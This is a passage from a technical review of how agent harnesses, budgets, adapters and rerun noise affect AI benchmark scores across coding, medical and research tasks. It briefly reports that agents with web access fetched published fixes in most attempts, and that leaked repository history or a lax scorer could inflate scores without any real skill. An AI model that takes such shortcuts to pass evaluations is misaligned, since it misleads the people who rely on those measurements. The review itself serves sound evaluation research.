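Here σ is the standard deviation between reruns and δ is the difference to be detected. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. One run is enough to detect a 10-point improvement. Devstral-2's 29-point gap between harnesses is therefore far larger than chance would explain, but a module that seems to add 2 points in a single run may add nothing. Liu and Han use reruns in their harness study for this reason.

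Smaller benchmarks are noisier. If tasks succeed or fail independently, cutting 500 tasks to 100 multiplies the standard deviation by √5 and the required number of runs by five. In the three-by-three grid, the two runs of each pairing never differed by more than one task, although with this much noise they would typically differ by about 2 to 4.5 points. Such close agreement is surprising, even though the noise estimate comes from other models.

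The gains from the full harness are large enough that they would still be clear with more noise than that, but the changes in ranking are less certain. Zhang and colleagues count six out of nine comparisons in which two models swap places between harnesses. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one more task solved in one of two runs.

Selecting the best of many configurations makes the problem worse, because the winner has usually been lucky. In Liu's sweep of 32 subsets, the agent with only tools came first with an F1 of 0.284 but averaged 0.233 over ten runs. An agent with four modules had the third-highest score among those with tools, but its ten-run average was the lowest of the eleven agents with tools that Liu lists. Only 16 of the 32 subsets got ten runs, so at least half of the scores behind the Shapley values come from a single run.

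*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that does not come from random differences between reruns. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that this number can mislead when some runs finish without a real attempt, for example because the agent ran the wrong program, so it also reports the variance among real attempts alone.

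Reruns on the same tasks can't show whether a result would hold on different ones. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeatedly resampling their tasks. The best harness's lead over the runner-up was clearly above zero in only two of 20 combinations of model and task type.

### Unequal budgets and badly fitted adapters

More runs don't help if the comparison favours one side. Harnesses have default limits on time, steps and output that can decide the result. Wang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's default output limit cut off tool calls on 15 of 32 clinical calculation tasks, and that ZeroClaw stopped giving the model access to tools after about 11 rounds. They raised both limits before the main comparison, because otherwise they would have measured settings that any user can change in a minute.

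Time limits have a similar effect. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving the model HY4 from the harness CodeBuddy to DSH raised its score by 11.0 points. Among runs that finished in time, the gap was 8.6 points. Excluding unfinished runs is an imperfect correction because slow runs are often on hard tasks, but it suggests that most of the gain came from something other than the time limit.

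A comparison with equal step limits can still be unfair if other resources differ. In the three-by-three grid, every agent had 50 steps, but the minimal harness could fill a context of 200,000 tokens and the other two only 32,000. With GPT-5.4, the minimal harness used almost twice as many tokens as the full one but scored lower, so the full harness's lead didn't come from a larger token budget. When a harness makes extra model calls to check its work, experimenters have to decide whether to equalise steps, tokens, time or cost, and the ranking can depend on that choice.

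An adapter is the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, passing in the task and collecting the answer. A poor adapter can make a good agent fail. In the medical study, agents were supposed to write their answers to a file, but on two of the four task types, 14% and 17% of the answers appeared only in the final message. Wang and colleagues accepted answers in either place. Reading only the file would have cut the scores of the model Gemma 4 on clinical calculations from 0.06–0.13 to 0.00–0.05, and changed which harness scored highest with it on the patient histories. Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, also reports an adapter effect.

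The opposite fault hides differences between models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which agents download trade records from an unreliable source. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer checked only the format and the agent's own report, so invented records earned as much as correct ones. After the team left the harness's decisions to the model and checked the records against the true ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. Neither change was enough alone. With the original harness, even the accurate scorer gave every model the same result.

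## Benchmark comparisons of one model in several harnesses

Much of the support for the claim that the harness matters most comes from cases in which one model scored very differently in two harnesses. In some of these cases, the two agents also spent different amounts of money or submitted their answers in different ways, so the gap in scores also reflects those differences.

### Kept and discarded reasoning on ARC-AGI-3

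In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, both at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites 99.9%, which comes from the Provider Adapter harness at a lower effort setting. The scores also depend on how many actions the model needs compared with human players, so they aren't pass rates.

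The harnesses ran the same model on the same games but differed in what the model could carry over from one request to the next. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts the conversation when it grows long. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game. The table gives the scores in per cent at all six effort settings.

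| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

Raising the effort from low to max adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the adapter, where scores are so close to 100% that more effort can add little. Still, the pattern fits the idea that extra thinking partly replaces the thinking that the Standard harness discards. At max effort, the adapter run cost $17,332 and the Standard run cost $26,098, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the adapter's lead.

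OpenAI had described the mechanism two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and compacting old messages instead of dropping them raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

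OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of the newer model also showed a higher score with the two changes. Both organisations report the changes together, so the scores don't show how much each contributes. OpenAI adds that it trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning. The Standard harness therefore removes reasoning that the model has learned to rely on, and part of the gap comes from this mismatch between harness and training.

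ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the context features its developer built for it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%, also with the adapter.

### Purpose-built and general-purpose harnesses

The largest gaps between harnesses on software tasks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks through shared testing infrastructure. They ran one of the benchmarks, a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in two harnesses. SWE-Agent has an interface built for editing code repositories, while the HAL Generalist Agent has general tools and also runs on scientific and customer-service tasks. The table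 shows three models from HAL's results page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, and uses Zhang and colleagues' identification of the harnesses.

| | SWE-Agent | Generalist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% ($506) | 34% ($128) | 34 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% ($163) | 12% ($58) | 34 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% ($259) | 6% ($87) | 48 |

HAL held the model, tasks and scoring fixed but not the spending, and the SWE-Agent runs cost about three to four times as much. Most entries are also single runs. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same harness scored 54% and 68%, so scores on 50 tasks vary considerably between runs, though not enough to explain gaps of 34 points or more.

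Zhang and colleagues say these gaps are much larger than the spread between models within either harness. That is true of the three models in the table, whose scores span 22 points in SWE-Agent and 28 in the Generalist. But in HAL's full table, SWE-Agent scores range from 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 72% for Sonnet 4.5 at high effort. With a weak model included, the spread is 48 points, as large as the largest gap between harnesses.

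Some of the lowest scores may reflect technical faults. HAL's table lists OpenAI's o3 at 46% in one entry and 0% in another, although the 0% run cost more ($586 versus $483). A model that does that much work and solves nothing may have a problem with its connection to the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently, and they had to repair several after OpenAI removed an API option for o3 and o4-mini. If a similar fault remained, it would inflate the 48-point gap for o4-mini.

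In its newsletter, the research group Epoch AI puts the effect of switching harness on SWE-bench Verified scores at up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5's gap is about a third of the one HAL found on a sample of the same tasks. One likely reason is that Epoch AI mainly has in mind coding products such as Claude Code and OpenHands, rather than a general assistant with no special tools for code.

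Gaps between harnesses can be even smaller when every harness suits the task. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source coding harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK) on 50 command-line tasks. Switching harness changed a model's pass rate by only 0 to 8 points, but it changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

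The gaps between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified also come from 2025 models. By September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the tasks with the minimal mini-SWE-agent harness, so another harness could add at most 3 points.

### Harness-Bench and Claw-SWE-Bench

Two benchmarks from 2026 deliberately vary the harness. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in six harnesses on 106 tasks, including office work, coding and data analysis. Every pairing had the same starting files, budget, time limit and scoring, but each harness kept its default prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. NanoBot averaged 76.2 across the eight models and OpenClaw, an open-source general assistant, averaged 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points.

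Each pairing attempted each task only once, but a harness's average covers 848 attempts, so luck should have little effect on it. One badly matched model couldn't produce the gap alone. The score needs careful interpretation because it multiplies task completion by marks for the agent's conduct, such as how well it used tools and recovered from errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, itself one of the eight models, gave those marks. The gap on completion alone is 21.6 points, so the marks aren't its main source. NanoBot also used fewer tokens than OpenClaw.

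The design can't show which part of NanoBot helped, and Yao and colleagues make no claim about that. Default settings may be part of the reason, since OpenClaw's output limit could have cut off tool calls, as it did in the medical study by Wang and colleagues. Many of the failures were basic output errors, with 36.4% of failed runs breaking a required output format, for example with malformed JSON, and 11.1% leaving out a required file or other output.

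*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose harnesses on 350 software repairs in eight programming languages. The task prompt, container, one-hour time limit and method for collecting the finished patch were the same for every harness, but each kept its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rules. In the first version of the study, which had five harnesses and one run per pairing of harness and model, the gap between the best and worst harness was 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but 12.5 with GLM 5.1. Changing the model inside OpenClaw moved the score by up to 29.4 points.

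The 27.4 and 29.4 aren't comparable, so they don't show that harness and model matter equally. The 27.4 is the range over five harnesses with the more sensitive of two models, and the 29.4 is the range over nine models. A range tends to grow with the number of options, and choosing the more sensitive model raises the harness figure.

A later version covers seven harnesses and three models, with three runs per pairing. The largest gap between harnesses, again with Qwen 3.6-flash, is 24.3 points. With the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scores range from 71.5% to 81.7%, a gap of 10.2 points. The nanobot harness scored 10.3 points below the best harness with Qwen but only 2.1 points below the best with DeepSeek.

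The most striking result in Claw-SWE-Bench is a comparison of two adapters. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 19.1% of the tasks through a minimal adapter and 73.4% through a full one. Over three repeats, the averages were 19.3% and 71.2%. The model and harness were the same in both cases, so the gap of 52 to 54 percentage points is not a difference between harnesses.

The benchmark accepts only a patch, a text file in a strict format that lists the lines to add and remove. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write this file itself in its final message, and a wrong line number or a missing line break could make the whole patch unusable. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's own software generated the patch, which cut the share of unusable patches to below 1.5%. The full adapter also gave step-by-step instructions and removed stray files from the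 patch, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test these changes separately.

### The best harness and the best model on Terminal-Bench

The teams that submit agents to public leaderboards decide which pairings of model and harness appear. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, each team brings its own harness and picks the models to run in it. Guo and colleagues explain that official submissions attempt each of the 89 tasks five times and may not change the limits on time, processor, memory or storage.

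*How good is your harness?* presents a statistical method for such data, which attributes the variation in agents' scores to their models and their harnesses. Four scores show the basic idea. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 results of two models in two harnesses, in per cent:

| | Terminus-Kira | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8 | 68.5 |

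Switching from Terminus-2 to Terminus-Kira adds 11.8 points for Opus and 6.3 for Gemini, about 9 on average. Switching from Opus to Gemini adds 5.6 points in Terminus-2 and 0.1 in Terminus-Kira, about 3 on average. In this small sample, the harness has a larger effect than the model, and the effect of each depends on the other.

Suppose nobody had submitted Opus in Terminus-2. If the effects of model and harness simply added up, Opus would trail Gemini by 0.1 points there too and score 68.4%. Its actual score is 62.9%, so the estimate is 5.5 points too high. The developers of Terminus-Kira tuned it for Opus 4.6, which may be why Opus's score drops more than Gemini's in a different harness. Any method that compares models and harnesses through an incomplete leaderboard risks the same kind of error, since submitters tend to choose pairings that work well.

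*How good is your harness?* applies its method to the leaderboard and finds that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. These findings are weaker than the claim that the harness matters most, and they fit Guo and colleagues' view that the leaderboard doesn't support crediting the harness alone. Both gains depend on which models and harnesses are included, as does the variance ratio in the three-by-three grid.

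### Real advantages and flaws of measurement

A gap in benchmark scores between two harnesses running the same model reflects real harness value if someone using both for the same work would also notice the difference. Gaps that come from purpose-built tools meet this condition. For example, a developer who repairs software with SWE-Agent benefits from its editing interface, though the advantage may disappear on other kinds of work.

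A company that runs GPT-6 Astra in a harness that discards its reasoning does have a worse agent. But any harness can fix this by turning on two settings, so the gap is a poor measure of the value of elaborate harness design. The settings can matter a great deal elsewhere too. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference that the developer MiniMax reported on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own API and the standard Chat Completions format. Dropping reasoning also distorts model rankings, because it lowers the scores of models that depend on that reasoning.

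A faster harness can raise a model's score when the time per task is limited. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from the codex harness to the slower terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that allowing more time per task closed the gap.

Missing adapters are a measurement flaw, because nobody who uses OpenClaw at work needs the model to type out a patch by hand. Leaked answers are another measurement flaw. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their containers still held the project's later history, including the correct fix. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw by 8.0 points, so a harness that encouraged the model to search the history could have scored higher without being any better at repairs.

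Single runs tend to exaggerate the largest gap in a study. The fall from 27.4 to 24.3 points in Claw-SWE-Bench fits this pattern, although the set of harnesses also changed. Noise can easily produce a gap of a few points on 50 tasks, but not the gaps of more than 20 points in these studies.

Models may perform better in a harness their developer chose, but the reason is unclear. Zhang and colleagues list Grok 4 at 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and at 72–75% in the harness of its developer, xAI. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers fit model and harness to each other, which helps users of that product, but the higher scores don't show that the same harness would help another model. Epoch AI also warns that customising a harness for each model risks fitting the harness to the benchmark.

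Outsiders can't always check such results. *Meta-Harness* (2026) notes that several teams optimise directly for Terminal-Bench 2.0. An agent called ForgeCode had the benchmark's top score with Claude Opus 4.6, 81.8%, but the Meta-Harness team couldn't reproduce it from the public code and suspected that it depended on unpublished components.

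## Controlled experiments that swap the whole harness

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared each harness swap with a rerun of the same model in the same harness, to separate the effect of the harness from rerun noise. Swapping one production harness for another mostly changed how many tokens a coding task used, except in a few pairings of model and harness.

### Reruns as the yardstick

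Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They kept most of each harness's default settings but limited all three to 300 steps and turned off web access. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs.

All seven models attempted the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that human annotators had rated as taking more than an hour. The table shows the number of tasks solved in each run.

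| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each harness ranked first with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When scores were averaged over all seven models, the largest gap between two harnesses was 1.5 points, and its 95% interval included zero.

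Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 447 easier tasks, 445 of which produced usable scores. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2, so an average difference of more than 2 points is unlikely. The results for single models are less precise, but eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

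The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash results show how a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. That run alone would have suggested a harness effect, but over both runs the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

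Liu and Han also counted flips, meaning tasks that an agent solves in one run and fails in another. On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun flipped 13% of outcomes at the median, a harness swap also flipped 13%, and a model swap flipped 26%. Flips go in both directions and mostly cancel, so pass rates change less than individual outcomes do.

*GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on building the same 47 browser games in two harnesses. The model met the requirements for 18 games in each harness, but only ten of those games were the same, so 16 games passed in one harness and failed in the other. Without a rerun in the same harness, the experiment can't show how many of those results would have changed even if the harness hadn't.

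Equal flip rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p in one harness and q in another, and the runs are independent. Two runs in different harnesses disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same harness disagree, on average over the two harnesses, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The difference is:

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

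If a better harness raised the chance of success on every task from 50% to 60%, the pass rate would rise by 10 points but the flip rate by only 1. Equal flip rates are therefore evidence against the idea that each harness reliably solves its own set of tasks, but they provide little evidence about a modest advantage spread over many tasks. Only the limits from the larger task set can address that possibility.

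A more direct test also showed no sign of specialisation. With the two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at 12 cases in which two harnesses got different results on a task in both runs. The same harness did better both times in five cases, and the better harness changed between runs in the other seven.

The model also usually edited the same files after a harness swap, even though the harnesses offered different tools. For pairs of attempts, Liu and Han divided the number of source files that both had edited by the number that either had edited, so 1 means identical sets. The average was 0.80 for a rerun, 0.79 for a harness swap and 0.74 for a model swap.

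### Where the harness did matter

OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B had the clearest loss, scoring 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger task set. Liu and Han traced part of this gap to the output cap, the limit on the length of a single model response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response hit the cap, but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended on an incomplete response, and all but one of those attempts failed.

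To test this explanation, they reran OpenCode with a higher cap on 73 tasks where the original cap had ended an attempt. Over two runs with each cap, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which could be chance (p = 0.076). The 13 extra successes amount to about 1.5 percentage points over two runs of all 445 tasks, so the cap may explain only a small part of the deficit.

OpenCode had the opposite effect with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the hard tasks it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This is the largest gap in 21 comparisons on those tasks, so luck may have inflated it, although OpenCode led in both runs. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model. An advantage measured with one model on one set of tasks may therefore disappear on another.

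A visible fault in a harness doesn't always cause many more failures. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent's uncompacted history outgrew the context window in 11 of 45 attempts at the hard tasks. Most of these attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses.

### Native against neutral harnesses

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested the common assumption among developers that a model works best in its own vendor's harness. He ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both models in deepagents, a vendor-neutral harness. Each model-harness pair attempted 80 tasks twice. The tasks came from private company code and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

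Opus solved 48.8% in its native harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% and 54.4%. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the result for Opus combines two opposite patterns. The native harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from company code and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

A test that shuffled the task labels gave p = 0.003 for the difference between the two patterns. But Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern. GPT-5.5 showed no such split, but it solved every contest problem in both harnesses, so those problems could not reveal a difference between them.

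How timeouts are scored also affects the result. With Opus, the neutral harness reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts and the native harness in one. The grader tested whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the neutral harness's 32 unfinished attempts passed. An earlier version of the plan counted every timeout as a failure. Under that rule, the neutral harness's pass rate would have dropped to about 43%, and the native harness would have led by almost 6 points.

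### What a null result on 45 or 80 tasks leaves open

A paired test of two harnesses uses only the tasks on which their results differ. In Liu and Han's study, two runs on the hard set typically differed on about six of the 45 tasks. If the harnesses are equally good, each of those six tasks is equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all six favour the same harness is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, just below the usual 5% threshold. With five such tasks the probability is about 6%, so the result would not be significant even if all five favoured the same harness.

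They calculate that an experiment on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, one would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. A null result for one model on 45 tasks therefore can't rule out a harness advantage of 10 points, which most developers would consider large.

With only 80 tasks, Arjmandi's results are similarly uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus runs from a 10.0-point disadvantage for the native harness to a 7.5-point advantage, and the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from −4.4 to 6.9 points. His task selection also limits how well the averages apply to the full collection, because he deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two native agents had disagreed in an earlier run. Those tasks made up 9% of the full collection but 30% of his sample.

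The same caution applies to Vats and Golev's results. Their largest gap was for MiniMax M2.5, which solved 38% of 50 tasks in Goose and 46% in OpenCode, a difference of 8 points with a 95% interval of 0 to 18. They ran each pairing only once, so the gap could be a real harness effect or ordinary variation between runs.

### Task, model and harness on a larger benchmark

A larger coding experiment also found small harness effects for most models. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three harnesses, with one counted attempt at each of 642 tasks. The pass rates, in per cent, were:

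| | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had little room to improve, so no harness could have helped them much. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi than in the other two harnesses, by 5.8 to 7.5 points.

Dan and colleagues attribute 32% of the variance in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model, 0.3% to the harness and 0.4% to the interaction between model and harness. The last three shares look small because each outcome is a single pass or failure, which depends heavily on the task and on luck. The medical study by Wang and colleagues divides the variance of average scores instead, so its 12% for the harness isn't directly comparable. Leaving out the task and the unexplained variance makes the two studies more comparable. Of the variance that remains in SWE-Bench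 Pro V2, the model accounts for about 80%, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

The unexplained 65% includes both rerun noise and any tendency of a harness to help on particular tasks, which can't be separated with one attempt per pairing. The harness share of 0.3% therefore means that the harnesses had similar averages, though the choice of harness may still have affected individual tasks.

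Scores on Agents' Last Exam, another 2026 benchmark, also vary more with the model than with the harness. According to Liu and Han, they span 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. Having more models widens the second range, but not enough to explain the gap. If scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both cases, the range across twelve would be only about 1.4 times the range across five, but here it is 3.4 times. Most of these results come from single runs, so some of the 4.9 points may be random variation between runs.

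### Tokens and cost

Harnesses often differ more in cost than in pass rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found that Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Over both runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

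A run's token use depends on the fixed text sent at every step, the history that accumulates, and the number of steps. The fixed text, mainly the system prompt and tool descriptions, takes up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

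How much the harness affects token use also depends on the model. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

Vats and Golev found a much larger gap of 40-fold. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, although their pass rates were 48% and 50%. The Goose figure is suspiciously low. It works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns, which is less than the fixed text alone that mini-SWE-agent sends at every step. OpenCode's figure works out to about 26,000 tokens per turn, which is more plausible for a long coding session. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes, and these could explain much of the gap.

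Arjmandi found an accounting error of this kind in his own study. Some software includes cached tokens in the input total and some reports them separately, and his program counted them twice for the neutral harness. After the correction, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the native one with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. He withdrew the earlier ratios of 2.6 and 1.8. The Opus ratio is still uncertain because token use wasn't recorded for 58 runs. It could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness incurred the missing costs.

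### Everyday, medical and research tasks

The largest harness experiment outside coding is *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which uses 100 everyday tasks based on requests to personal assistants. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant using a folder of conflicting listings, emails and budgets. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety. The study originally covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, and later expanded to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. The five harnesses were Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi.

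Average pass rates ranged from 42.2% to 44.7% across the five harnesses and from 18.8% to 62.5% across the models. The gap between the best and worst model within a single harness was typically 47.9 points, compared with 8.3 points between the best and worst harness for a single model.

Among the five best models the order reversed, and the typical gap between harnesses (9.6 points) was larger than the gap between models (7.9). Much of the harness gap came from Claude Code, where four of the five models had their lowest score. The exception was Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2. Without Claude Code, the typical gap falls to 3.8 points between harnesses and 6.3 between models. The harness effect among the strongest models therefore came largely from running other vendors' models in a harness built for Claude.

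A vendor's own harness wasn't reliably the best choice. Of the five OpenAI models, only GPT-6 Luna scored higher in Codex than in any other harness, and Claude Fable 5.2 did better in Hermes than in Claude Code. Koc and colleagues ran every pairing of model and harness three times at each of three effort settings, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. But an AI model graded 90 of the tasks, and it disagreed with human graders on about 10% of individual requirements.

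The harness mattered more on some medical tasks than on others. Wang and colleagues attribute 5% of the variance to the harness on clinical calculations and 25% on questions about long patient histories. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, random differences between reruns accounted for 40% of the variance, slightly more than the model did.

Many of the differences between harnesses came from whether the agent delivered an answer. Wang and colleagues compared five models on the calculations and the patient histories. In eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, scores differed between harnesses by only 0.02 to 0.06 out of 1 on the questions that every harness had answered. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 0.54. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, the harness ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations. As with OpenCode's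 incomplete responses, the model may have been able to do the work but did not finish it.

The strongest evidence for a large harness effect outside coding comes from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing and reading files. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) pre-registered the experiment, publishing his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. He ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The first harness was a ReAct loop, the second wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress.

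The effect of the harness depended on the model (p < 0.0001). The largest gap was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts are counted as failures.

Even the 14 points can't all be credited to the structure of the harness, because the tools also differed. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace had also planned to leave the models' extended reasoning on, but turned it off to save money. An explicit plan may help more when the model can't reason at length before acting.

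Comparing the two harnesses that shared the same tools is fairer, and it also shows that the same change of harness could help one model and hurt another. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% in the harness that planned first and 75.2% in the one with a planner, actor and rater. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% in the harness that planned first, clearly worse than in either of the other harnesses.

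### Why these results differ from the 7.8-to-1 ratio

In the three-by-three grid of closely matched models, harness variance was 7.8 times model variance. The table shows the same ratio for other experiments, calculated from their average scores.

| Experiment | Models | Harnesses | Harness variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-by-three grid | 3 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Liu and Han, larger task set | 4 | 3 | 0.06 |
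| Dan and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Dan and colleagues, without Inkling | 2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Koc and colleagues, models run in every harness | 18 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Koc and colleagues, five best models | 5 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, by type of task | 5 | 5 | 0.18–0.64 |

The range of models explains much of the disagreement. Narrowing ShellBench from all 18 models to the best five raises the ratio from 0.06 to 1.3, with the same harnesses and tasks. Removing Inkling from SWE-Bench Pro V2 has a similar effect.

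When models are closely matched, rerun noise also makes the ratio unstable. At the typical noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, three equally good models tested twice on 100 tasks would show a variance of almost 4 squared points by chance, so the grid's model variance of 2.37 may not reflect any real difference between the models. Dividing by a number this small and uncertain can produce a large ratio of almost any size. More repeated runs would give a steadier estimate.

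The grid also differed from the other experiments by including a deliberately basic harness. Liu and Han, Koc and colleagues, and Dan and colleagues compared harnesses already in use, whose developers have had time to fix obvious weaknesses. The grid therefore comes closer to measuring how much a poor harness lowers performance, while the other experiments come closer to measuring how much choosing between good harnesses can improve it.

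## Ablations of planning, tools and context management

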